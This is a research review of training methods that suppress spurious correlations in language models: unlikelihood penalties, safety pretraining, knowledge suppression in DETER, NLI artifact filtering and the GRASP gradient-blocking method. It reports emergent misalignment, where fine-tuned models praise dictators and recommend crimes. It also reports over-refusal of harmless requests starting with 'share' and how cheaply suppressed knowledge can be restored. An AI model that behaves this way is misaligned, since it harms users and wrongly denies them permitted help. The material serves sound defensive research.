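The repeated version of CRINGE used a classifier to label the model's own replies, then trained the model again with these added to the data. Because of this extra data, the fairest comparison with unlikelihood is a single round of CRINGE, which did better on both tasks. The 99.9% figure also comes from the same classifier that labelled the training replies, although a separate toxicity detector supported the result. In a third test, on general conversation, the two methods were almost equal, with unlikelihood scoring 17.5 and CRINGE 17.8 for word overlap with good human replies.

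Adolphs and colleagues did not test their method on a spurious correlation, and the method relies on the model's likely alternatives being acceptable. In the hobby example, it would choose "fashion" as the alternative to "shopping" 60% of the time, which would teach the model to prefer one stereotype to another.

### Is it better to start early?

Korbak and colleagues also compared pretraining with later correction. They took ordinary models after half or nine tenths of their training and fine-tuned them on the remaining tokens with each of the five methods. None of these models matched conditional training from the start. On personal data, conditional pretraining scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 after fine-tuning on half the tokens and 0.0023 after fine-tuning on a tenth.

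The models corrected later also saw fewer marked sentences, so this comparison does not separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. It also provides little evidence about unlikelihood specifically. Korbak and colleagues report that the advantage of pretraining tended to be larger for methods that worked well in general, and unlikelihood worked well only for toxicity.

Later work has mostly used marks and rewritten text instead of penalties. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, inserted a warning mark into harmful passages while pretraining models with 1.7 billion parameters. During generation, they discarded continuations that made the mark likely. After further training on mathematics, which often weakens safety training, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests. A model that saw the marks only during fine-tuning complied with about 30%. The marks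 probably explain only part of the gap, since the pretraining text of the model with 8% compliance also seems to have included rewritten harmful passages, refusals and moral lessons. Without the marks, those changes reduced compliance from 38.8% to 20.0%.

Filtering alone made Maini and colleagues' model less safe. When they trained it only on the safest text, its compliance with harmful requests rose to 43.8%, possibly because it had never learned to recognise them. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) similarly reports that models pretrained on some toxic text were more toxic at first but easier to correct. These results support letting a model learn a pattern before suppressing it, although too much toxic text seemed to reduce the benefit.

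Marks may also help because training uses each token both as a prediction target and as context for later predictions. Removing the loss on a token changes only its use as a target. In tests with corrupted training text, *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) found that removing the loss on predictable corruptions repaired none of the damage, while marking them repaired about 40%. A name that triggers a stereotype does so as context, so penalising the name itself would not address the problem.

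Safety interventions may work better when they start partway through pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced marks, rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, the models were generally safest when these started at 20% or 60%. When the marks were used to steer generation, starting at 0% was best. Models with later starts saw less of the added material, but safety did not simply rise with the amount.

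### Suppressing medical knowledge

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ran the closest recent test of a penalty during pretraining, in *DETER*. They wanted to make dangerous knowledge hard to restore in models that anyone can download and retrain, and used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary updates, they made one update with negative likelihood on the most medical of the removed documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match one pretrained on the whole corpus.

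| Method, models with about 1 billion parameters | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with a penalty during pretraining | 2.09 million |

This is good evidence that early suppression can last longer than later removal, because the unlearning method used as many medical tokens as the penalty did. However, the unlearning method used a different loss, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining text, so a determined user could still undo the suppression with little compute.

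Glarou and Jaggi also varied when the penalty started while keeping the number of penalty updates fixed. In all three model sizes they tested, starting after 60% of pretraining made the knowledge harder to restore than starting immediately. In the largest model, restoring it took 16.0 times as many tokens as after filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for the immediate start. But the late start did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology, which overlaps with medicine.

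Negative likelihood did not ruin these models, although its loss has no minimum. Frequent ordinary updates probably limited its effect. It also gave a better trade-off than six other losses, including a version that stopped once a token's probability fell below that of a uniform guess. The comparison did not include unlikelihood.

They also compared penalising whole documents with penalising only the medical words. The narrower penalty did less damage to biology, relative to medicine, in three of four comparisons, but it made medical knowledge easier to restore. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that precision also helps when filtering, since removing individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities.

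A link between names and topics would be harder to suppress this way. The penalty in *DETER* worked best when filtering had already removed most medical text, which kept ordinary training from reinforcing what the penalty was meant to suppress. Developers cannot easily filter out every sentence that connects Sarah with sandwiches without also losing ordinary information about people and food. None of these pretraining experiments compared a model's output across names or social groups.

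## Misleading word cues in inference datasets

Unlikelihood training can also help produce cleaner training data for a different model. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) uses it this way for natural language inference. In this task, a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

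SNLI, a widely used dataset for this task, has about 550,000 such pairs. Its creators showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph and asked for one hypothesis per label. To contradict the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", one worker wrote that the woman "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Many workers negated the caption in this way. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that words like "nobody" and "no" were strong signs of contradiction, while vague words like "animal" and "outdoors" suggested entailment. "Cat" also suggested contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

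The right label depends on how the two sentences relate, so a word in the hypothesis should not determine it. Models that see both sentences use these cues anyway. The best model that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93.4% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest, which are now called SNLI-hard. Word overlap is another false cue. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, still treat shared words as a sign of entailment and negation as a sign of contradiction.

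### Penalising a hypothesis after the wrong label

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write new examples, each consisting of a premise, a label and a hypothesis, in that order. After likelihood training alone, the hypotheses often did not fit their labels. The researchers therefore added an unlikelihood loss, called the label penalty here. For each training example, the program keeps the premise P and the hypothesis H, replaces the correct label with a wrong one, l′, and computes

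label penalty = −[sum over tokens t in H of log(1 − p(H_t given P, l′ and the earlier tokens of H))]

The full loss is the likelihood loss plus 0.5 times this penalty. Suppose the premise is "Four kids playing soccer in a field" and the contradictory hypothesis is "The children played with bubbles". Likelihood training makes "bubbles" more probable after the label "contradiction", and the penalty makes it less probable after "entailment".

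The label penalty applies equally to words that fit the label because of their meaning and words that fit because of the crowdworkers' habits. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that "nobody" occurs in 2,381 SNLI training examples, 2,368 of them contradictions. The penalty would therefore fall on "nobody" almost exclusively after the other two labels, which could strengthen the false cue. The generator did reproduce such cues, since the filter described below rejected about 85% of its SNLI-style examples. Wu and colleagues did not report the rejection rate for a generator without the label penalty, so the penalty's effect on the cues is unknown.

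### Filtering examples with a z-statistic

To measure the cues, they used a statistic from Gardner and colleagues, who hold that no single word should predict the label:

z = (share of examples with the label − 1/3) / √((1/3 × 2/3)/n)

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word. For "nobody" and contradiction, the share is 2,368/2,381 = 0.9945 and the denominator is 0.00966, so z is 68.4. A word unrelated to the label would usually have a z between −2 and 2.

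The z-statistic measures how clear the evidence for a link is, not how strong the link is. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) lists 340 uses of "nobody has" in SNLI, all in contradictions, and 33,127 uses of "in the", 42% of them in contradictions. These figures give z-statistics of 26 and 33, so the weaker link scores higher. Román Jaimes treats "in the" as noise and uses a measure that ranks it lower. But weak links in common words can still affect a model. When Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI model single words on their own, the probability of the associated label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with high z-statistics than for words with low ones.

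Wu and colleagues' filter computes the z-statistic for words, pairs of words, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only classifier. Before each batch of data, it finds the 20 features most strongly linked to each label in the examples accepted so far, then rejects any new example that has one of these features together with the linked label. The strongest feature for each label had a z-statistic above 420 in SNLI and no higher than 17.5 in the final filtered dataset.

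Filtering SNLI by itself left only 127,000 of its 549,000 examples, which is why the researchers wanted to generate more.

### Penalising the cue words

To waste less of the generator's output, Wu and colleagues trained it further with another unlikelihood loss, which does target spurious correlations. They ran the filter on the original dataset and used likelihood training on the accepted examples. In the rejected ones, they penalised the tokens that carried a false cue, with a weight of 1, and used likelihood training on the other tokens. If the filter rejected a contradiction because of "nobody", for example, the penalty applied only to "nobody". For features not tied to a particular word, such as length, it applied to the whole hypothesis. Penalising every token of every rejected example made the output ungrammatical.

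The generator still made many mistakes. A BERT classifier trained only on its raw output scored 75.4% on SNLI. The score rose to 88.6% when a larger classifier, trained on the original SNLI, first discarded examples whose label it considered less than 95% likely. However, the larger classifier may have learned the false cues itself and may discard correct examples that lack them.

### Results on ordinary and adversarial tests

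The table shows the accuracy of BERT classifiers trained on three versions of the data. One version adds filtered new examples to the original dataset, and another filters both the original and the new examples. The models in the first two columns were trained on versions of SNLI, and the others on versions of MNLI. HANS contains pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on word overlap. The last column averages accuracy over seven kinds of adversarial test, including HANS.

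| Training data | SNLI | SNLI-hard | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS | Adversarial average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 75.9% | 54.4% | 71.2% |
| Original and filtered new examples | 90.7% | 81.8% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 62.6% | 74.3% |
| Both filtered | 88.1% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 79.2% | 67.7% | 75.4% |

Filtering everything gave the best scores on the difficult tests but lowered accuracy on the ordinary ones, where the false cues still help. The largest gain was on HANS, although scores there varied by several points between training runs. The score on a group of stress tests, which includes added negations and spelling errors, rose only from 69.2% to 69.3%. The improvement was smaller for stronger models, averaging 2.3 points across five difficult tests for RoBERTa-base and 1.2 points for RoBERTa-large.

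### How much did the penalties contribute?

Wu and colleagues also trained BERT on datasets that left out parts of the method. These are the results on SNLI-hard.

| Training data | Examples | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 549,000 | 80.34% |
| Original and unfiltered new examples, label penalty only | 1,142,000 | 80.85% |
| Original and unfiltered new examples, both penalties | 1,142,000 | 81.45% |
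| Original and filtered new examples, both penalties | 1,142,000 | 81.78% |
| Both filtered, label penalty only | 549,000 | 82.20% |
| Both filtered, both penalties | 549,000 | 82.35% |

When both sources were filtered, a generator trained with only the label penalty produced a gain of 1.86 points over the original data. Further training with the cue penalty added 0.15 points, well within the variation between runs. Without the filter, it added 0.60 points, a little over twice the standard error.

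The improved scores are therefore not evidence that unlikelihood training removes spurious correlations. The label penalty was meant to correct labels, and even that effect is uncertain because no experiment omitted the penalty. The fall in the z-statistics follows almost directly from a filter that rejects examples with high z-statistics. The test scores come from BERT classifiers that were not trained with an unlikelihood loss.

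The dataset sizes are better, though indirect, evidence that the cue penalty works. The generator trained with both penalties produced about 2.03 million SNLI-style examples that passed the label check, and the filter accepted 808,000 of them, or 40%. It accepted only about 15% from the generator trained without the cue penalty. The extra training thus made false cues rarer in the generated text before filtering.

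However, the generator was also trained with likelihood on examples already free of the strongest cues, and this could have had the same effect without a penalty. A suitable control would be a generator trained further on only the accepted examples.

### Changing the data or changing the loss

Developers can also leave the data as it is and change the classifier's loss. One such method, product of experts, trains the classifier together with a model that receives only the hypothesis. It multiplies their probabilities for each label, rescales the products to sum to 1, and computes the likelihood loss on the result. Suppose the hypothesis contains "nobody" and the hypothesis-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other labels 0.05 each, while the classifier gives each label one third. The combined probability of contradiction is 0.90. If contradiction is right, the loss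 is only 0.11, so learning the cue would reduce the classifier's loss very little. If entailment is right, the loss is 3.00, and the classifier has to use evidence in the premise to reduce it. After training, developers use the classifier without the hypothesis-only model.

When trained on the original SNLI, product of experts scored 82.9% on SNLI-hard, about the same as ordinary training on the fully filtered data, and kept accuracy on the ordinary test at 90.3%. Combining it with the filtered data raised the SNLI-hard score to 84.5% but lowered the ordinary score to 87.7%. The comparison somewhat favours product of experts, because Wu and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each test set.

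Developers can train any model on the changed data, as they can with name scrambling. But removing examples can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would make "no" a sign of the other two labels.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *FinNLI* when they applied the filter to hypotheses that Llama 3.1 wrote about financial documents. Before filtering, "might" was associated with neutral hypotheses, with a z-statistic of 56.8. Afterwards, its z-statistic was 25.8. They describe this as a reduction, but their table shows the word associated with contradiction instead.

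Cues can also survive in combinations of words, a point Schwartz and Stanovsky made about balancing. Serrano and colleagues gave some SNLI examples more weight in training to make 3,866 individual words less informative about the label. Average imbalance fell from 0.057 to 0.040 for these words but rose from 0.059 to 0.122 for a sample of word pairs. Models trained on the reweighted data still did better on examples where a word had its usual label. Wu and colleagues' filter covers word pairs but not longer combinations.

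Another option is to add examples that contradict the cue. Román Jaimes had a language model rewrite the premise so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same, which makes a word like "nobody" equally common with two different labels. After fine-tuning on these pairs, a small classifier labelled both versions correctly in 81.0% of test cases, up from 63.5%. The same procedure produced the test pairs, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with their style. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports a less encouraging result from an earlier experiment in which people did the editing.

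### Later generators

The problem persists when more capable language models write the examples. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses chose the right label for 72% of SNLI examples and 88% of examples written by GPT-4. GPT-4's examples therefore seem to contain cues similar to those in the crowdworkers' examples, and these cues seem to predict the label more reliably.

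Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *IBADR*, used neither a penalty nor a list of features and got better results than Wu and colleagues. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on only 2,000 examples, so that it would learn mostly the easy cues, and sorted the data into groups by how confident this copy was in the right label. They then trained a second copy to write examples with a mark showing their group, and used it to generate new examples for groups in which the first copy had been less confident. A BERT classifier trained on the original MNLI and the new examples scored 71.7% on HANS and 85.2% on ordinary MNLI examples, compared with 67.7% and 82.6% for the fully filtered data of Wu and colleagues. Without the marks, its HANS score fell to 63.1%.

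The marks also caused a new spurious correlation. When Wang and colleagues always requested the group with the fewest cues, the generator kept writing pairs in which one sentence was the other with "not" inserted. They reduced this by choosing at random among the groups with fewer cues and retraining the first copy as new examples came in.

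## Correlations that cannot be listed as tokens

Unlikelihood training needs a list of the tokens to penalise, or at least a program that marks them. A program can find a word such as "nobody", but other correlations concern a text's style, its politics or the kind of character a model adopts, and no one can list all the words that express them. Researchers have tested several methods that need neither a list nor a program of this kind, many of them on a fault called emergent misalignment.

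### Insecure code and praise for dictators

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers, which researchers call misaligned, to questions unrelated to code. Some praised dictators or recommended crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48.

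*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on flawed advice about other subjects, such as car maintenance, has the same effect, and that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only two of 12 open models, and stopping the fine-tuning early usually avoided it.

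Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, attribute emergent misalignment to a spurious correlation. The training examples were code with hidden, subtle flaws, as if a malicious programmer had written it. The task required only flawed code, but the model also learned malice. The paper's main evidence is a control experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which the user asked for the same insecure code for educational purposes. Fine-tuning on those examples did not make the models misbehave more broadly.

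The control experiment also shows why a list of tokens would not help. The code was the same in both datasets, so penalising it would block the task without targeting the malice. The answers about dictators were not in the training data, so developers could penalise them only after discovering them. A judge could then flag misaligned answers, but the penalty would also fall on harmless words in those answers, and the model could express the same attitude in other words.

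In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) found that some tokens contribute much more than others to the misalignment that fine-tuning causes. They took about 7,000 answers containing bad medical advice and scored each token by how much fine-tuning had raised its log-probability. They then fine-tuned a new 1-billion-parameter Llama model, leaving out the loss on the highest-scoring 40% of tokens. The model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned 0.4% of the time, compared with 8.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.0% when they left out a random 40% of tokens instead.

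The high-scoring tokens included "completely", "safe", "only" and "just", which are harmless in most sentences. A developer could leave out the loss on them in these answers, but penalising them everywhere would damage the model's language. The new model also learned less of its task, which may partly explain why it behaved better. Its perplexity on unseen bad advice was 12.5, compared with 6.3 after ordinary fine-tuning.

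### How GRASP finds and blocks a direction

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, GRASP, needs neither a list of tokens nor labelled examples of the fault. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves each of the model's weight matrices W unchanged and trains a small correction ΔW to add to it. The method has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, so that it learns the unwanted behaviour along with the task.
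2. Break each ΔW down into a sum of simple patterns of the form σuvᵀ, using singular value decomposition. Here v is a pattern in the layer's input, u is the pattern the layer adds to its output in response, and σ is the strength. Keep u and v for the strongest pattern.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original. Before each update, remove the part of the gradient g that lies along the stored pattern:

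new gradient = g − (uᵀgv) × uvᵀ

Suppose u and v are both (1, 0), so that uvᵀ has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. A gradient with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3) becomes one with rows (0, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3). Training can no longer change the top left entry, so it keeps its original value. The model retains whatever it had already learned about malicious programmers, but fine-tuning cannot make it rely on that more. The likelihood loss still applies to every token.

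The constraint is exact only for simple gradient descent. With AdamW, the optimiser that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used, ΔW could still include some change along the blocked pattern. They measured how closely ΔW aligned with that pattern, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found an average of 0.72 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 with GRASP.

### The spurious pattern has to be the strongest

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the strongest pattern is close to the spurious one under certain conditions. They split each example's gradient into a spurious part and a task part, and make three assumptions:

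- The spurious part has the same direction in every example and varies only in strength, with an average of a.
- The task is complex. The average task gradient has size m and is spread about evenly over r directions, and individual examples vary randomly around it.
- The spurious part is much stronger than the task part, so a is much larger than m.

Let the overlap between the strongest pattern and the spurious one be 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The theorem states that

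overlap ≥ 1 − 2m/(a√r) − (a noise term that shrinks as the dataset grows)

If the spurious part is five times as strong as the task part and the task covers 16 directions, the overlap is at least 0.9, ignoring noise. If the task part is twice as strong as the spurious part, the bound is 0, so it doesn't guarantee any overlap.

The theorem depends most on its third assumption, that the spurious pattern is stronger than the useful one, because it does not otherwise distinguish the two. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this is plausible because the original model can already write code but assigns low probability to a malicious character in every example, and improbable features produce larger gradients. When the assumption fails, the theorem guarantees nothing, which they regard as a strength. But the procedure would still find and block the strongest pattern. If developers fine-tuned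 a model to answer in French, that pattern might well be French. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the patterns before deciding whether to remove them, which leaves the decision to human judgment.

Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, cite a theoretical result that no method can tell spurious factors from causal ones without extra information. In GRASP, that information is the assumption about strength, which does not always hold. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned all the weights of several models on classification tasks and then deleted the weakest patterns instead. This narrowed the accuracy gap between examples that fit a shortcut and examples that did not by 23% to 68%, while lowering accuracy by less than two points. They did not find the same structure in models trained with LoRA,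 so their results do not contradict those for GRASP, but a pattern's strength evidently does not always indicate whether it is spurious.

### Results on code, medicine and money

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues first tested GRASP on the insecure-code data with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They asked the model eight general questions 100 times each and counted misaligned answers. They also measured how often it wrote vulnerable code on the task it had been fine-tuned for, where a higher rate is better. The original model wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time.

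| Training | Misaligned, coherent answers only | Misaligned, all answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation | 0.5% | not reported | 84.8% |
| Blocked direction from labelled answers, 1 pass | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Blocked direction from labelled answers, 2 passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
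| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Concept ablation, an earlier method, deletes chosen directions from the model's internal activations during fine-tuning. It scored worse than GRASP on both measures with available figures. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues derived the blocked direction from judge-labelled answers, misalignment returned on the second pass through the data, possibly because the model learned another way to express the same character. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), blocking selected internal features reduced misalignment by up to 95%, but misalignment also returned with prolonged fine-tuning.

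GRASP also slowed the learning of the task, and the results on early stopping suggest that slower learning can itself prevent misalignment. The comparison does not include an ordinary model stopped when it wrote vulnerable code 86% or 92% of the time, which would be a useful control.

The second dataset contained 7,049 conversations with subtly wrong medical advice. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%. The model scored 2.28 out of 5 for following the instructions to give bad medical advice, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. Training with GRASP's directions deleted from the activations left 1.3% of answers misaligned but raised the score to 2.85, so neither approach was better on both measures.

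The third dataset consists of 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. The model's political lean on unrelated subjects such as immigration and gun control, scored from 0 (left) to 1 (right), averaged 0.336 before fine-tuning, 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.397 with GRASP. GRASP therefore prevented more than half of the drift. The substance of the model's financial advice scored 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP, so both methods made the advice worse, though less so with GRASP.

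Nadaf's results are less encouraging for methods that change the gradient. Nadaf extracted the directions in which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations differed between prompts describing the speaker as reckless and prompts describing the speaker as cautious. Removing these directions from the weight gradient during fine-tuning had no effect (26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the removal). Removing them from the activations reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning its narrow task. In a test closer to GRASP, Nadaf blocked changes along directions shared by the weight updates of three misaligned models, which reduced misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%. GRASP's success may depend on taking a separate pattern for each weight matrix from a fine-tuning run on the same data.

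### Negative examples against planted cues

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tests which training methods resist spurious cues planted in the training data. It compares likelihood training on good answers with DPO and with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad. It does not test unlikelihood training, but DPO and KTO also learn from bad answers, so the comparison is indirect evidence about negative signals.

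Each cue appeared in 10% or 90% of the training data. In one dataset, for example, the good answers contained a date and the bad ones did not. The table shows average accuracy for the 3, 8 and 70 billion parameter Llama models on a wider range of questions, first with the cue at 10% and then at 90%.

| Task and pattern in the good answers | Likelihood training | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
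| Mathematics: result between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Documents: certain common words | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Documents: a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Documents: answer late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Documents: always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
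| Instructions: a three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |
| Instructions: fixed last word, short sentences | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.9% → 4.2% | 0.1% → 0.2% |
| Instructions: fixed last word, one banned word | 0.0% → 0.0% | 11.9% → 13.3% | 0.2% → 0.6% |

DPO and KTO were more accurate on mathematics questions, while likelihood training was usually more accurate on questions about documents. DPO was the most stable and never lost more than three points as the cue became more common. Likelihood training lost 36 points when most of the good answers were "no answer".

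This stability is weak evidence for negative signals, because the methods also differed in how much they trained the models. Likelihood training made three passes through the data, while DPO made one, and its learning rate was nearly seven times that of DPO. DPO's accuracy on documents stayed near 30% whatever the cue, which would be expected if it had barely changed the models. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of the correlation. A model could add an unnecessary date to every answer and still be right, and Shuieh and colleagues did not report how often this happened.

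A negative signal can even strengthen a cue. If only the good answers contain dates, lowering the probability of the bad answers favours dates, and an unlikelihood penalty on the same bad answers would too. Working against the cue would require bad answers that contain dates, or a program that marks unnecessary dates in the model's own text. Someone would have to know about the cue to provide either.

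### Refusals triggered by "share"

Safety training can itself create spurious correlations. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. In VLGuard, a dataset for teaching such models to refuse unsafe requests, over 80% of the harmless requests began with "what", while "share" occurred only in unsafe ones. A model fine-tuned on this data learned to use the first word as a cue for whether to refuse. They measured this by rewording harmless requests to begin with "share" and unsafe ones to begin with "what".

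They tried two unlearning losses in place of training on refusals. One was negative preference optimisation, the loss in BiasUnlearn, which differs from unlikelihood in comparing the probability of unsafe text with its probability under the original model. The other loss, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), does not involve token probabilities:

loss = ‖M(x) − c × v‖²

Here M(x) stands for the model's internal activations when it reads an unsafe request x with a harmful reply, v is a random vector and c is a constant. Training pushes the activations towards a meaningless value. Chen and colleagues combined each loss with ordinary fine-tuning on harmless requests to preserve the model's abilities.

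The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with one attempt per reworded request.

| Training | Unsafe replies to unsafe requests | Same, starting with "what" | Refusals of harmless requests | Same, starting with "share" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 74.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 0.2% | 24.7% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 2.5% | 7.0% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
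| RMU | 1.3% | 5.1% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The first word had much less influence after unlearning than after fine-tuning on refusals. But Chen and colleagues applied the unlearning losses to the original model, which had not yet learned the cue. Their results are therefore evidence that unlearning can avoid creating the correlation, but they don't show whether it can remove an existing one. They also did not compare unlearning with balancing the data so that "what" and "share" each occurred equally often in safe and unsafe requests, which would be the counterpart of name scrambling.

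Like unlikelihood training, these losses do not specify what the model should say instead. After RMU, 94% of replies to unsafe requests were irrelevant, and fewer than 5% were refusals. Accuracy on four general sets of questions about images fell by at most 1.8 percentage points.

### Could a program find the targets?

The word "share" is easy to penalise or balance once somebody has noticed it. *UNMASK* describes a way to find such cues automatically in text classification data. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. A program keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits examples to remove a pattern without changing their meaning. The pattern counts as a shortcut only if the edits lower the classifier's confidence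 in the associated label.

This last test distinguishes patterns that are merely in the data from patterns the model uses. Of ten patterns in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a stronger classifier, on six. In film reviews, many words predicted the label, but removing them while preserving the sentiment barely changed BERT's predictions, so none of the 13 patterns tested counted as a shortcut.

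Rules of this kind could replace the fixed set of features that Wu and colleagues used to choose which tokens to penalise. A language model would write a text, a program would run the rules on it, and the unlikelihood loss would penalise the words that matched. This would work best for rules that detect a phrase. It would work less well for rules about the length of a text or the number of items in a list, because no single token determines those properties.

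The test for whether a model uses a shortcut would also have to change. Editing the input and comparing two probabilities is enough to test a classifier, but testing a chatbot would require comparing many replies, as in the tests with swapped names. This comparison would also show how strongly to penalise each word, but not what should replace it.

Someone would still have to decide which patterns are spurious. For example, in a set of human-rated answers, the program found that apologetic refusals to safety questions always had the same label. Refusing may be the right response to a dangerous request, in which case penalizing it would make the model less safe.

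If developers can identify the irrelevant part of the input, changing the data may be simpler than penalising the output. Gui and Ji replaced the events in logic puzzles with random letters, in both training and testing. After training on 100 examples, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 83.8% of puzzles that contradicted common sense, compared with 61.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. On puzzles that agreed with common sense, it solved 89.0%, compared with 99.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

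*UNMASK* cannot handle style, topic or hidden attitudes, because these cannot be written as true-or-false rules about the surface of a text. For example, a rule that checks only a model's code cannot distinguish a security flaw written to teach a class from one written to deceive a user.
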